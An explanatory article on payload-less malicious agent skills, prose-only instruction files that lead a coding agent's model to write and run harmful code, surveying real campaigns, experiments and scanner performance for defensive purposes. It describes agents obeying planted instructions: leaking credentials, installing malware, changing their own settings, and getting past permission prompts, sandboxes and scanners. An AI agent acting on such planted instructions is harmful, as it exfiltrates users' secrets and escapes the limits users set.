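# Malicious code that a language model writes during a conversation: why static analysis misses it and how to detect it

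## How instructions in a package become running code

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as files, the network and a shell (the program that runs typed commands), which it uses to carry out tasks. Many agents also accept add-ons written by strangers, which are folders of instructions that people download from public marketplaces. An attacker can publish a malicious folder that contains only prose, so someone who searches it for code beforehand will find none. The agent's own model writes the harmful code from those instructions while working on an ordinary request, and the agent then runs it.

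### The agent loop

The agent framework, also called a harness, is the software around the model that loads instructions, runs the model's tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The framework sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. For the shell tool, the main argument is a command. The framework runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single request, until the model returns a message for the user.

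The model only writes a command as text, and the framework runs it as a process. The command can be a whole program, since a shell can run a twenty-line script as easily as it can list a directory. Coding agents routinely write new code and run it immediately, so a framework cannot treat new code as a sign that something is wrong.

### What a skill contains

The add-ons are called skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, count several dozen agent products that have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Codex. Community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security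 review before publication. In February 2026, a coordinated campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace and used them to steal credentials.

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a directory with one required file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a header that gives a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The text after the header can take any form. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional.

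A folder that holds only prose is therefore a complete and valid skill. Most of the skills that ship with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work this way. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, they give the model detailed instructions and let it do the work with its tools. A defender who finds no code in a package learns almost nothing about whether code will run.

### From the marketplace to the user's machine

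*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's use of a skill into retrieval, contextualization and execution stages.

Retrieval begins at startup, before the user has typed anything, when the framework places the name and description of every installed skill in the prompt. Each skill's entry takes up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments). Agent Skills' *Adding skills support*, a guide for developers of agents, reports that when a request arrives, most implementations rely on the model's judgement to choose a skill and do no keyword matching. The model judges by the description, which the skill's author wrote, so an attacker can aim a skill at whichever requests look most profitable.

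Contextualization means that the full text of SKILL.md enters the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and it usually stays there. In Claude Code, the text arrives as a single message and remains through later turns. If the conversation grows so long that the framework has to summarize it, the framework re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, within an overall budget. The developers' guide recommends this kind of protection because an agent that loses a skill's instructions partway through a task gets worse at the task without any visible error. The same protection can also keep malicious instructions in the context window.

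A skill runs through the same agent loop, with its text now in the prompt. The model proposes actions, and the framework runs them with whatever permissions the user has given the agent. Li and colleagues describe a "consent gap" at this point. The user approves a skill based on its description and perhaps a glance at its text, but the approval covers anything the agent can do, in every later session. The approval also remains valid when the skill changes, so the skill's author can rewrite the instructions after installation without needing new approval.

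Permission prompts offer only limited protection against such instructions. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) took a published skill for editing presentations and added a line telling the agent to run an extra script after each edit, which uploaded the presentation to an outside server. They then asked Claude Code to change a slide and, when it requested permission to run Python commands, chose the option not to be asked again. The upload was also a Python command, so it ran without another prompt. The same upload failed in Claude's web interface, which blocked outgoing traffic except to package managers, but the researchers then found another way to leak data there.

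A skill's access depends heavily on where it runs. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, which now offers optional isolation. A skill's header may include an "allowed-tools" field. In Claude Code, this field waives the permission prompt for the listed tools during the turn that invokes the skill, so a skill's author can use it to pre-approve the skill's own actions. Despite its name, the field does not restrict which tools the skill can use. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores the field.

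### Why the model follows the text

Prompt injection attacks exploit a language model's inability to tell reliably which parts of its input are instructions. The user can type the hostile instruction (direct prompt injection), or a third party can plant it in something the agent will read during a task, such as a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection). Many defences against planted instructions are based on the assumption that web pages and emails are data, which makes any instruction inside one suspicious. The defence can then flag the instruction or train the model to ignore it.

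*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) points out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions, so a defender learns nothing by detecting them. The defender has to work out whether any of them are harmful, which can depend on the setting. An instruction to share a summary with the team is routine when the agent is editing internal documentation, but it causes a leak when the agent is handling passwords.

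Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's values through separate channels, so that a value could never become part of the query. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no second channel. The model receives both the skill author's instructions and the material the skill works on as natural-language text.

They also describe an activated skill as having the same authority as the system prompt, the text in which an agent's operator sets its basic rules. That is truer of the skill's name and description than of its body, which in many frameworks reaches the model as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers can train a model to give tool output less authority than the user's words, but this probably helps the defender little in practice. Skills would be useless if the model gave their text no weight, and the developers' guide recommends adding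 a passage to the prompt that explains how and when to use them. Models still differ in how they respond to the same malicious skill.

### The payload-less attack

A payload is the code or commands that do the harm. In an ordinary malicious skill, the payload sits in a bundled script or in a snippet inside SKILL.md. In a payload-less attack, the package contains no harmful code, and the agent's model writes that code from the package's instructions. The name describes only the package, since a payload exists and is running by the time any harm occurs. Attackers can also hide a payload in other ways, such as scrambling it or downloading it later, which call for different defences. The term is becoming established, and *CoRedSkill* (2026), a paper on another kind of attack, uses it for skills that induce an agent to generate code at run time.

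Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three versions of one data-stealing skill, which they tested in Claude Code with the model MiniMax-M2.7. One version contained the source code, another contained text with an explicit payload, and the third contained only prose. Security tools stopped the first two but classified the prose as benign. Given the prose version, the agent then wrote the missing script and leaked the credentials. This single example doesn't show how often the attack works, but it does show that all the steps can happen in a real product.

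*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) distinguishes attacks that consist of instructions from conventional malware. In these attacks, the operating system never executes the payload, and the agent carries out the attack by following the instructions. Payload-less attacks involve a further step, because the model follows the instructions by writing code, which the operating system then executes. Defenders can monitor that execution.

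Liu and colleagues also supply a compact notation. They write an agent as

A(M, U, S, T)

where M is the model, U the user's request, S the text of the loaded skill and T the set of available tools. The output is a sequence of actions, a₁ to aₙ, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them is the harmful action that the attacker wanted. A scanner, meaning a tool that inspects a package before installation and returns a verdict, computes something else. It assigns a score Φ(S) to the skill and lets the skill through if the score falls below a threshold δ.

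Φ takes only S as input, while A also takes the model, the user's request and the available tools. The same S can be harmless if the model refuses the instruction, the request never causes the skill to load, or the tools don't include network access. Li and colleagues point out that inspecting a skill's contents cannot reveal every behaviour those contents will produce across all the requests users might make. It is also safer to treat A as probabilistic, since a model given identical inputs can write different code on a second attempt or decline to write any.

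In the notation, T has to include everything the tools can reach, as well as the tools themselves. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) stress in *AgentTrap* that two people can run the same model in the same framework and still face different risks, because their machines hold different credentials, local instruction files and sandbox settings. For example, a script that collects passwords does no damage on a machine that has none.

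### A harmless example, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to see a payload-less attack without harming anyone. The tester writes a skill for turning meeting notes into agendas. Its SKILL.md explains how to lay out an agenda and adds, in plain prose, that a summary of the computer's local settings must be recorded at a test address. A small program on the same computer listens at that address, so nothing leaves the machine. The tester has also added a made-up password to the settings. It opens nothing and serves as a canary, a fake secret whose appearance anywhere else proves a leak. The user then asks for an agenda without mentioning settings.

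| Step | What happens | Files on disk | The code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Installation | The user installs the skill, and a scanner can inspect it | SKILL.md, the notes, the settings with the canary | Does not exist |
| 2. Startup | The framework copies the skill's name and description into the prompt | No change | Does not exist |
| 3. Request | The user asks for an agenda, the model selects the skill, and the text of SKILL.md enters the context | No change | Does not exist |
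| 4. Writing | The model drafts the agenda, then writes a tool call containing a short script that reads the settings and sends a summary | The agenda appears | Exists for the first time, as text in the model's output |
| 5. Running | The framework passes the script to the shell | Possibly a script file, possibly nothing new | Runs with the user's permissions |
| 6. Arrival | The listening program records the canary | No change | Has finished |
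| 7. Reply | The model reports that the agenda is ready | SKILL.md is identical to the file at installation | Remains only in the framework's log, if it keeps one, or in a leftover script file |

The model writes the code at the fourth step, after every check on the package has finished. The code may exist for less than a second and never be saved to disk. A second scan of the package at the end would give the same result as the scan at installation, because the package has not changed. If the tester repeats the experiment, the model may write the script in another programming language or compress it into one command, so a fingerprint of the first script would not reliably detect the next one.

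### Terms for inspecting and confining code

Static analysis examines files without running them, for example by searching for suspicious strings or parsing a program into its grammatical structure. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) adopts this setting for skills. Its defender obtains the package before deployment and analyses the metadata, instructions and scripts, but does not observe what happens after execution.

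Dynamic analysis means running something in a controlled environment and observing what it does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined it with static analysis in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a large survey of real marketplaces. They collected 98,380 skills and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, using text matching for code and a language model for the prose instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container, recorded its network traffic and file access, and planted fake keys as canaries. The monitoring picked up at least one warning sign in 762 cases, and manual review confirmed 157 skills as malicious. A payload-less skill is harder to test dynamically because the package contains no program to run, so the tester has to run an agent with the skill loaded and give it a task.

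A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. In the canary example, if a sandbox had blocked connections to the test address, the model could still have written the script, but the script would have failed. Which tools a sandbox covers matters as much as how strict it is. Bolin notes that the sandbox Codex describes to its model applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

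A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. Ordinary programs must make one to reach the disk or the network. A system call monitor would therefore record that the canary script opened the settings file and then made a connection, whichever programming language the model used.

Neither reading settings nor opening a connection is suspicious by itself, since programs routinely do both. Information-flow tracking, also called taint tracking, connects the two events by following data from where a program reads it to where the program sends it. A tracker would label the contents of the settings file as private, carry the label over to the summary that the script builds from them, and raise an alarm when labelled data reached the network. Tracking is harder if the model reads the settings into its context first and writes the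 summary itself. The private data then passes through the model, and a tracker that follows only the script's variables doesn't label the summary as private.

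## Which payloads are absent from the package and which are only hidden

In the agenda example, the harmful script did not exist until the model wrote it. Most of the malicious packages on record have payloads that exist in advance, but in places where a quick reader will not notice them, such as an encoded block, a worked example in the documentation or a server behind a link. News reports tend to describe both kinds as skills that look clean. Defenders have to tell them apart because a tool that unpacks encoded text can recover an encoded payload, but no tool can recover code from prose that never contained any.

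Attacks fall into six types according to where the harmful code comes from.

| Source of the harmful code | What exists at scan time | What appears later | Defence this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bundled script | The complete code, in readable form | Nothing new | Static analysis before installation |
| Examples or templates in the documentation | The code, as text in a document | The agent's copy, perhaps adapted to the task | Static analysis of documents as well as scripts |
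| Packed or encoded code | The code in altered form, usually with the means of restoring it | The readable code | Decoding before the scan, or a test run |
| A web address | The address and a reason to visit it | Code or further instructions from the server | Limits on downloads and network access |
| Prose alone | Instructions only | Code that the agent's model writes | Review of what the instructions would cause, then limits and monitoring when the code runs |
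| Malware that calls a language model | A working program with prompts inside it | Code that the model returns | Ordinary malware detection, and cutting off access to the model |

One attack can belong to several types, for example when an encoded command downloads a program. An investigator with a log of what ran can classify an attack by searching the package for the harmful command, first as written and then after decoding. If neither search finds it, the investigator can check the content of any address the agent visited. The model is likely to have composed the command itself only if that check fails too.

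### Code that is already in the package

In the simplest case, the payload is a few malicious lines in a script in the package, and a scanner can read all of it. In their survey of marketplaces, Liu and colleagues describe an arithmetic skill whose calculation script also opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's computer.

An agent can help deliver malware that it did not write. The security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or as MCP servers (programs that supply an agent with extra tools). According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026), the repositories' ZIP files carried a program that installs an information stealer. When Island asked for a certain kind of free skill, Claude Code recommended a legitimate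 one but also passed on a malicious repository's installation steps, including one to dismiss a Windows security warning. On other attempts, it examined that repository more carefully and did not recommend it. Because the attackers had finished the malware beforehand, ordinary antivirus methods apply regardless of how the user found it.

Attacks hidden in documentation examples are easier to confuse with payload-less attacks, because the agent itself writes out the code that runs. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique Document-Driven Implicit Payload Execution, or DDIPE. When a user asks for a program, the agent treats the examples in the loaded skill as reference implementations, reuses them in its own code and runs the result. An attacker can put harmful lines inside an otherwise useful example, or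 inside a configuration template that the agent applies unchanged. The skill never openly requests anything harmful, so the model has no suspicious request to refuse.

Qu and colleagues generated 1,070 such skills from 81 starting examples and tested them with five models in four agent frameworks. Between 11.6% and 33.5% of the attacks got past the defences, depending on the combination of model and framework. Skills that gave the harmful instruction openly never succeeded in the best-defended setup. When the researchers removed the framework's own protections, 219 previously dormant payloads ran with one model and only 5 with another.

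In a DDIPE attack, the attacker still writes the harmful lines, and they are in the document when it is scanned. Static analysis caught 90.7% of the skills, and only 2.5% got past both static analysis and the models' refusals. This result depends on the scanner reading code blocks in documents as carefully as it reads scripts. Defenders have far less of an advantage against pure prose. The distinction between hidden and absent payloads can also become less clear if an agent adapts an example heavily, such as by translating it into another programming language. The running code would then be new, although a scanner could still have found the original.

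Packing and encoding change how code looks without removing it. Base64, for example, turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can reverse it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill whose README file began with a Base64 command followed by 22 MB of filler, which made the file larger than many scanners will process. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, returned a clean verdict. A scanner that skips a file should report it as unexamined, because the file may contain a payload, as this one did.

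Encoded code must be decoded before it can run, which gives defenders a second chance to catch it. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes SkillCloak, a research tool that disguises malicious skills without changing their behaviour. The researchers who built it countered it by running each skill in a sandbox and watching for the restored code.

Attackers hide instructions as well as code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers malicious skills that keep some of their text out of a reviewer's sight. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills in October 2026, but that figure is not a count of malicious skills. Liu and colleagues also searched for hidden instructions, including text in comments and in invisible characters. Such text is in the file at scan time, and software that reads the raw characters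 can find it. Finding it does not show where the payload is, because a hidden sentence might start a bundled script, point to a download or ask the model to write the code. The type each skill belongs to depends on which of these its hidden sentence does.

### Code that arrives from a web address

The best-known campaign against skill users, ClawHavoc, relied on downloads. It hit ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer. According to Unit 42, Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills there in early February 2026. Li and colleagues give a figure of 1,184 for a campaign in the same month, which is probably a later or wider count. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account had published more than 300 of the skills.

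The skills listed a fake setup step for the agent to complete first. In many of them, this step decoded a Base64 command that downloaded and ran an information stealer. The stealer took browser credentials, saved passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. Some skills sent Mac users through a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could replace the payload without editing the published skill.

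The Decoder notes that the skills themselves often looked clean. They contained an instruction to fetch the stealer, which was a finished program on a server. The model contributed nothing to the instruction or the stealer. A defender could have searched for the setup step, blocked the server or recognised the stealer when it arrived. Even so, in May 2026 Unit 42 found the same template still in use in two skills for financial traders, with a new server and a different stealer.

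A payload's address can also be in a configuration file. Google Cloud describes a real one that the code editor Visual Studio Code reads when a user opens a project folder. Its settings made the editor download code from GitHub and run it in memory. An AI tool at VirusTotal flagged the file based on the behaviour its settings implied, and a human analyst confirmed that it was malicious.

In a demonstration published in June 2026, the security company AIR went further and left out any command to download a program. It built a competent skill for making promotional web pages. The skill referred the agent to an outside documentation page for a Google design tool, on a domain that AIR owned. Its instructions were to treat the page as authoritative and to handle installation without troubling the user, which are ordinary instructions for a new tool. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation.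 After people had installed the skill, AIR changed what the link led to.

Much of this story comes from AIR, which sells security products. The firm says that preparing the experiment took less than an hour, that every scanner it tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, passed the skill, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* points out that nobody has independently confirmed the number of agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the traces on GitHub. The skill file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR's announcement, along with the request to add it to a popular collection and the review of that request. The file contained no malicious code, and the linked domain was not Google's. The misleading link and its acceptance by a popular collection are therefore well established. *A fake AI agent skill passed every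 security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the payload collected only the user's email address, so nobody came to serious harm.

The same skill could have carried two different attacks. If the altered page offered a script to download, the harmful code would exist on AIR's server, and a defender who fetched the page at the right moment would find it. If the page held only more prose, the agent's model would have to write the code, and a defender who followed the link would find none. Checking the link once is not enough in either case, because the page can change afterwards. A reviewer could copy the documentation into the package and stop the agent from fetching a newer version, but the copy could then go out of date.

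Content behind a link can turn harmful even when the skill's author is innocent. Documentation often includes placeholder domains, which are addresses meant only as examples. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the company Manifold Security found such domains sending Mac users to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub.

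A case from October 2026 resembles a payload-less attack more closely than any of these. In the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, the company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file, a text file in which developers leave instructions for coding agents. It was written as a long set of engineering guidelines aimed at Codex, and it led the agent to try to install function-color, a malicious package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever's software blocked the installation and that nobody knew how the file had got there. A website may have saved it. According to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed in a harmless test that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without the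 user's agreement.

The researchers then replayed the file. Codex carried out the installation in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a stand-in that only opened a calculator. Before installing anything, Codex changed its own computer-wide settings, so later sessions in any folder would also run the attacker's command.

The text file held no malware, but the complete malware was on npm, where it had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever could easily stop this fetched payload because security firms already knew the package by name as malicious. A script that a model had just written would have had no package name to look up.

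Forever's researchers also wrote their own file with instructions for Claude Code to save a setting that would redirect its traffic to their server. The agent did so in about half of the attempts, and the traffic included the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account without running any code. A defender who watched only for malicious programs would have missed this, so changes to an agent's settings need to be monitored too. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports the researchers' advice to check those settings for unfamiliar server addresses and never to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

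### Malware that calls a model

In the attacks described so far, the victim's own agent reads the attacker's text. An ordinary malicious program can also contain its own prompts, send them to a model and run the code it returns.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it sent fixed prompts to a Qwen model through Hugging Face, an online service that hosts models. The prompts asked for Windows commands that would gather system information and copy documents. The program ran the returned commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

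PROMPTSTEAL shows that attackers outside the laboratory have relied on code that a model wrote during the attack. It is much easier to defend against than a payload-less attack, because the prompts and the code for contacting the model were in the program from the start, and a scanner can search for both. The attackers also depended on somebody else's service. Google thinks they probably used stolen access tokens, which a provider can revoke.

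The other well-known examples were not operational. PROMPTFLUX was designed to evade antivirus software by having Google's Gemini model rewrite the malware's source code, and one version was meant to do this every hour. Its developers had disabled the self-rewriting function in the samples that Google examined, and Google judged that the malware could not compromise a victim's device in that state.

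PromptLock, which ESET (2025) found in August 2025, is ransomware, malware that encrypts files so its operator can demand payment. It used fixed prompts to make a freely available OpenAI model write scripts that listed files, copied some of them out and encrypted them. The model ran locally, so blocking access to online model services would not have stopped it. ESET never saw PromptLock in a real attack. Academic researchers later told ESET that their prototype closely resembled the samples, and Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) traces the prototype to New York University.

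The compromise of Nx in August 2025 combined a bundled script with agents that were already on the victims' machines. Nx is a popular build tool that developers install from npm. According to Snyk, the attackers altered an automated workflow to steal the token used to publish Nx. They released malicious versions on 26 August, which stayed available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025). A script ran on installation and searched for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes how the script also checked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. The stolen data ended up in public GitHub repositories under the victims' own accounts.

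GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025), the entry in its database of known vulnerabilities, describes Nx packages containing code that scans files, collects credentials and posts them. The payload could therefore have been found before installation, although some coverage concentrated on the prompt, which was new. The payload would have been harder to recognise after installation, because an agent that the developer had installed and trusted did some of the searching. Google lists a stealer called QUIETVAULT, observed in real operations, that works in the same way, although its report does not name Nx.

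### Whether a purely payload-less attack has happened

No documented real attack has been confirmed as purely payload-less. To confirm one, an investigator would have to rule out ready-made code both inside the package and behind its links. Only experiments, such as the three-version test in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, have demonstrated the whole sequence.

A few real cases come close. Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill called letssendit, whose instructions led agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price and sell it to later buyers who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The harm came from the agents' own transactions, and Unit 42 mentions no separate malware. It does not establish whether the models composed the commands or followed ready-made ones. Another skill, money-radar,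 made agents recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The skill first downloaded its product list from the publisher's server, so part of the attack was outside the package but already written.

A campaign on the marketplace skills.sh is harder to classify. Attackers cloned existing skills and later changed the copies to steal credentials. One family of these copies reached 1.7 million downloads. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls the additions malicious code but does not specify whether they were scripts or instructions telling the agent to steal the credentials. If they were only instructions, this may be the first real attack without a payload.

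Attackers do write malicious instructions for agents. Liu and colleagues found two main strategies among their 157 malicious skills: stealing credentials by running remote code, and manipulating the agent through instructions in the documentation. Skills that used one tended not to use the other. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes real skills that alter what an agent will do in later sessions. Google searched a public archive of web pages and found some with instructions to leak a user's data or delete files. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that malicious instructions of this kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most looked like experiments by individuals. However, manipulating an agent does not always mean making it write harmful code, and the presence of an instruction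 on a web page does not show that any agent followed it.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Researchers find malicious skills largely by searching for suspicious patterns, and a carefully written payload-less skill contains few. Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that their first search had flagged and classed the other 94,093 as probably harmless. The language model that read the skills' prose in that search could have caught some payload-less skills, but it would probably have missed those whose instructions looked routine. The confirmed malicious skills are also a narrow sample, since one attacker produced 54.1% of them from templates.

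## Why scanning the package finds no malicious code

A search for suspicious patterns misses payload-less skills because most of the patterns describe code, and the package contains no code. More advanced static analysis does no better because it depends even more on code.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three package scanners at ClawHub, including tools from NVIDIA and Tencent, three more at skills.sh, and none at two other marketplaces. Some of these scanners use a language model to read the package. Others only apply fixed rules, and most skills contain little code for those rules to check. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88.5% of the 31,132 skills it examined had no bundled scripts. A scanner that treated missing scripts as suspicious would therefore flag most skills.

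### What each method needs

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from every byte of a file. Antivirus companies keep lists of hashes of known malware, and a scanner checks new files against them. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method catches only exact copies of files that someone has already reported. A signature describes a sequence of bytes or text that related malicious files share, so it can still match after small edits. Both methods need an earlier sample of the malware. In the agenda example, the scanner can hash SKILL.md, but nobody has reported that file before. An antivirus company might have recognised the harmful script, but the script isn't in the package. Hashes remain useful against people who republish a known malicious skill unchanged.

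Pattern rules can flag code without a sample of known malware to compare it with. A rule usually consists of a regular expression, which is a compact description of the text to match, and a severity rating. SkillScan, a tool built by Liu, Wang and colleagues, has rules for code that sends data to a web address, reads environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords), runs commands as an administrator, or downloads a script and immediately runs it. It also has keyword rules for prose, which match stock phrases for overriding an agent's instructions and mentions of folders where people keep their keys.

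Pattern rules therefore do cover SKILL.md, but they match its wording rather than its meaning. A rule might match the test address in the agenda skill, but the scanner couldn't block the skill for that reason, because harmless skills often contain web addresses too. Yang and colleagues measured this problem in skillscan-security, a separate open-source scanner with a similar name. Its rule for undeclared network access fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones.

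A syntax tree represents a program as nested parts, such as a function call and its arguments. With a tree, a scanner can distinguish a function call from a comment that mentions one, while pattern rules often confuse the two. To build the tree, the scanner needs source code and a parser for the programming language. The security company Trail of Bits found that Cisco's skill scanner applied its full set of static checks only to Python and Bash. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* recounts that the company contributed support for JavaScript and TypeScript, but every further language needs its own rules. A parser can also divide SKILL.md into headings and paragraphs, but if the skill is only prose, the resulting tree contains no function calls.

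Data-flow analysis is the static form of information-flow tracking. It needs a source (such as a line that reads the settings file), a sink (such as a line that opens a network connection), and the steps that carry the data from one to the other. The agenda skill mentions both the settings and the address, but it has no variables between them for the analysis to follow.

*From Instructions to Exploits* describes an analyser that covers a skill's prose instructions as well as its code. It uses only what is visible before the skill runs, so it can label a well-known password file as sensitive but may miss sensitive data in a location that has an uninformative name or that the agent works out only at run time.

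Capability comparison checks what a skill declares, in its description and permission fields, against what its code does. A calculator skill whose script opens a network connection would fail this check. If the package has no code, the tool has nothing to compare with the declaration. A person reading the agenda skill might well notice that writing an agenda doesn't require the computer's settings, but they would have to understand both the description and the instructions and compare them.

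Even a real mismatch is weak evidence of malice, because many authors describe their skills carelessly. Yang and colleagues examined the false alarms that scanners had raised over mismatches. In 43% of them, the skill did differ from its declaration, for example by overstating its functions or requesting unnecessarily broad permissions, but it wasn't malicious.

### A worked example of a risk score

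Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combine several of these methods into a score from 0 to 100. Five stages each examine the package, and the total is a weighted sum:

S = 0.15s₁ + 0.20s₂ + 0.30s₃ + 0.15s₄ + 0.10s₅ + bonus

The researchers chose the weights by hand. Data flow has the largest weight because harmless code rarely contains a complete chain that reads, transforms and sends data. The weights add up to 0.90. The remaining 10 points come from the bonus, which is 5 points when two independent stages find something and 10 when three or more do. SkillsMetric flags a skill that scores 25 or higher.

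The table applies the formula to a skill that contains only prose. The scores of 10 and 5 are invented for illustration, but the zeros are there because the skill contains no code.

| Stage | What it measures | Weight | Stage score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and code constructs, relative to the length of the text | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Statistical anomaly | Unusual byte patterns, such as those of encoded or encrypted data | 0.20 | 5 | 1.0 |
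| Data flow | Chains in the code that read, transform and send data | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability mismatch | Differences between the declared capabilities and the code | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 |

Different invented scores would rarely change the verdict. With three stages at zero, the total cannot exceed 35, and no bonus is available because the statistical stage doesn't count towards it. A skill with the maximum score for pattern density would need a statistical score of at least 50 to reach the threshold. Ordinary English is unlikely to produce either of those scores.

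A score of 2.5 is also typical. Chen and colleagues scored 138,133 real skills and found a median of 2.58, with 95% of skills at or below 16.77. They scored only the text of SKILL.md, not any scripts, so the comparison with a prose-only skill is fair. A threshold low enough to catch the example would flag more than half of the skills. The highest-scoring real skills were mostly legitimate security tools, such as those for testing a network's defences.

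The researchers also tested SkillsMetric on 266 malicious skills they had made themselves, and it caught 62.4% of them. It caught 26 of the 28 skills with code that sends data out, but only 5 of the 12 prompt injections, and those 5 contained blocks of code. It missed all 11 skills that destroyed files or damaged permissions, even though these also contained code. They used the same commands as ordinary clean-up scripts, so detecting them would have required knowing which files they were deleting and why. These groups are small, but they show that static analysis can also miss harmful code that is visible in the package.

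### How rule-based scanners perform

Rule-based scanners missed most of AgentTrap's 91 malicious packages, although some carry a payload, since many include helper scripts. Zhuang and colleagues report that Cisco's static rules flagged 26 of the malicious packages and 5 of the 50 harmless ones, while another scanner, based on regular expressions, flagged 31 and 7. VirusTotal flagged no packages, malicious or harmless.

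VirusTotal scored zero partly because of how the researchers built the test. They made 81 of the 91 packages themselves and, for safety, replaced dangerous destinations with inert ones, so antivirus companies had no earlier samples of those 81 packages and the destinations were harmless. In a larger test, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), VirusTotal caught 21.6% of 3,944 malicious skills and raised 4 false alarms on 4,000 harmless ones. Its detection rate varied by 66 percentage points across parts of the collection, and it rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when only real marketplace skills were counted. Two accounts had published 81% of those marketplace skills, and signatures work well against that kind of repetition, which a newly written skill without a payload wouldn't have.

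Several groups have tested Cisco's scanner, and the results depend heavily on the input and on how each group counted a detection. Yang and colleagues pooled seven datasets. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the scanner only the main instruction text of each skill. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) judged whether a skill was malicious by the number of alerts, while the other studies generally used the scanner's severity ratings.

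| Study | Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Static rules, whole packages | 29% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | Static rules, whole packages | 36% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Static rules, seven datasets | 36% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Local rules, instruction text only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Number of alerts | 91% | 55% |

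The 91% detection rate came with false alarms on more than half of the harmless skills. YARA, a widely used tool for writing signatures, caught the same 73 of 80 malicious skills in that study but flagged 49 of the 60 harmless ones. A detection rate is therefore of little use to a defender without a false-positive rate. Strict rules instead miss malicious skills. ClawHub's own rule engine raised no false alarms in Yang and colleagues' test but caught just 7.4% of the malicious skills.

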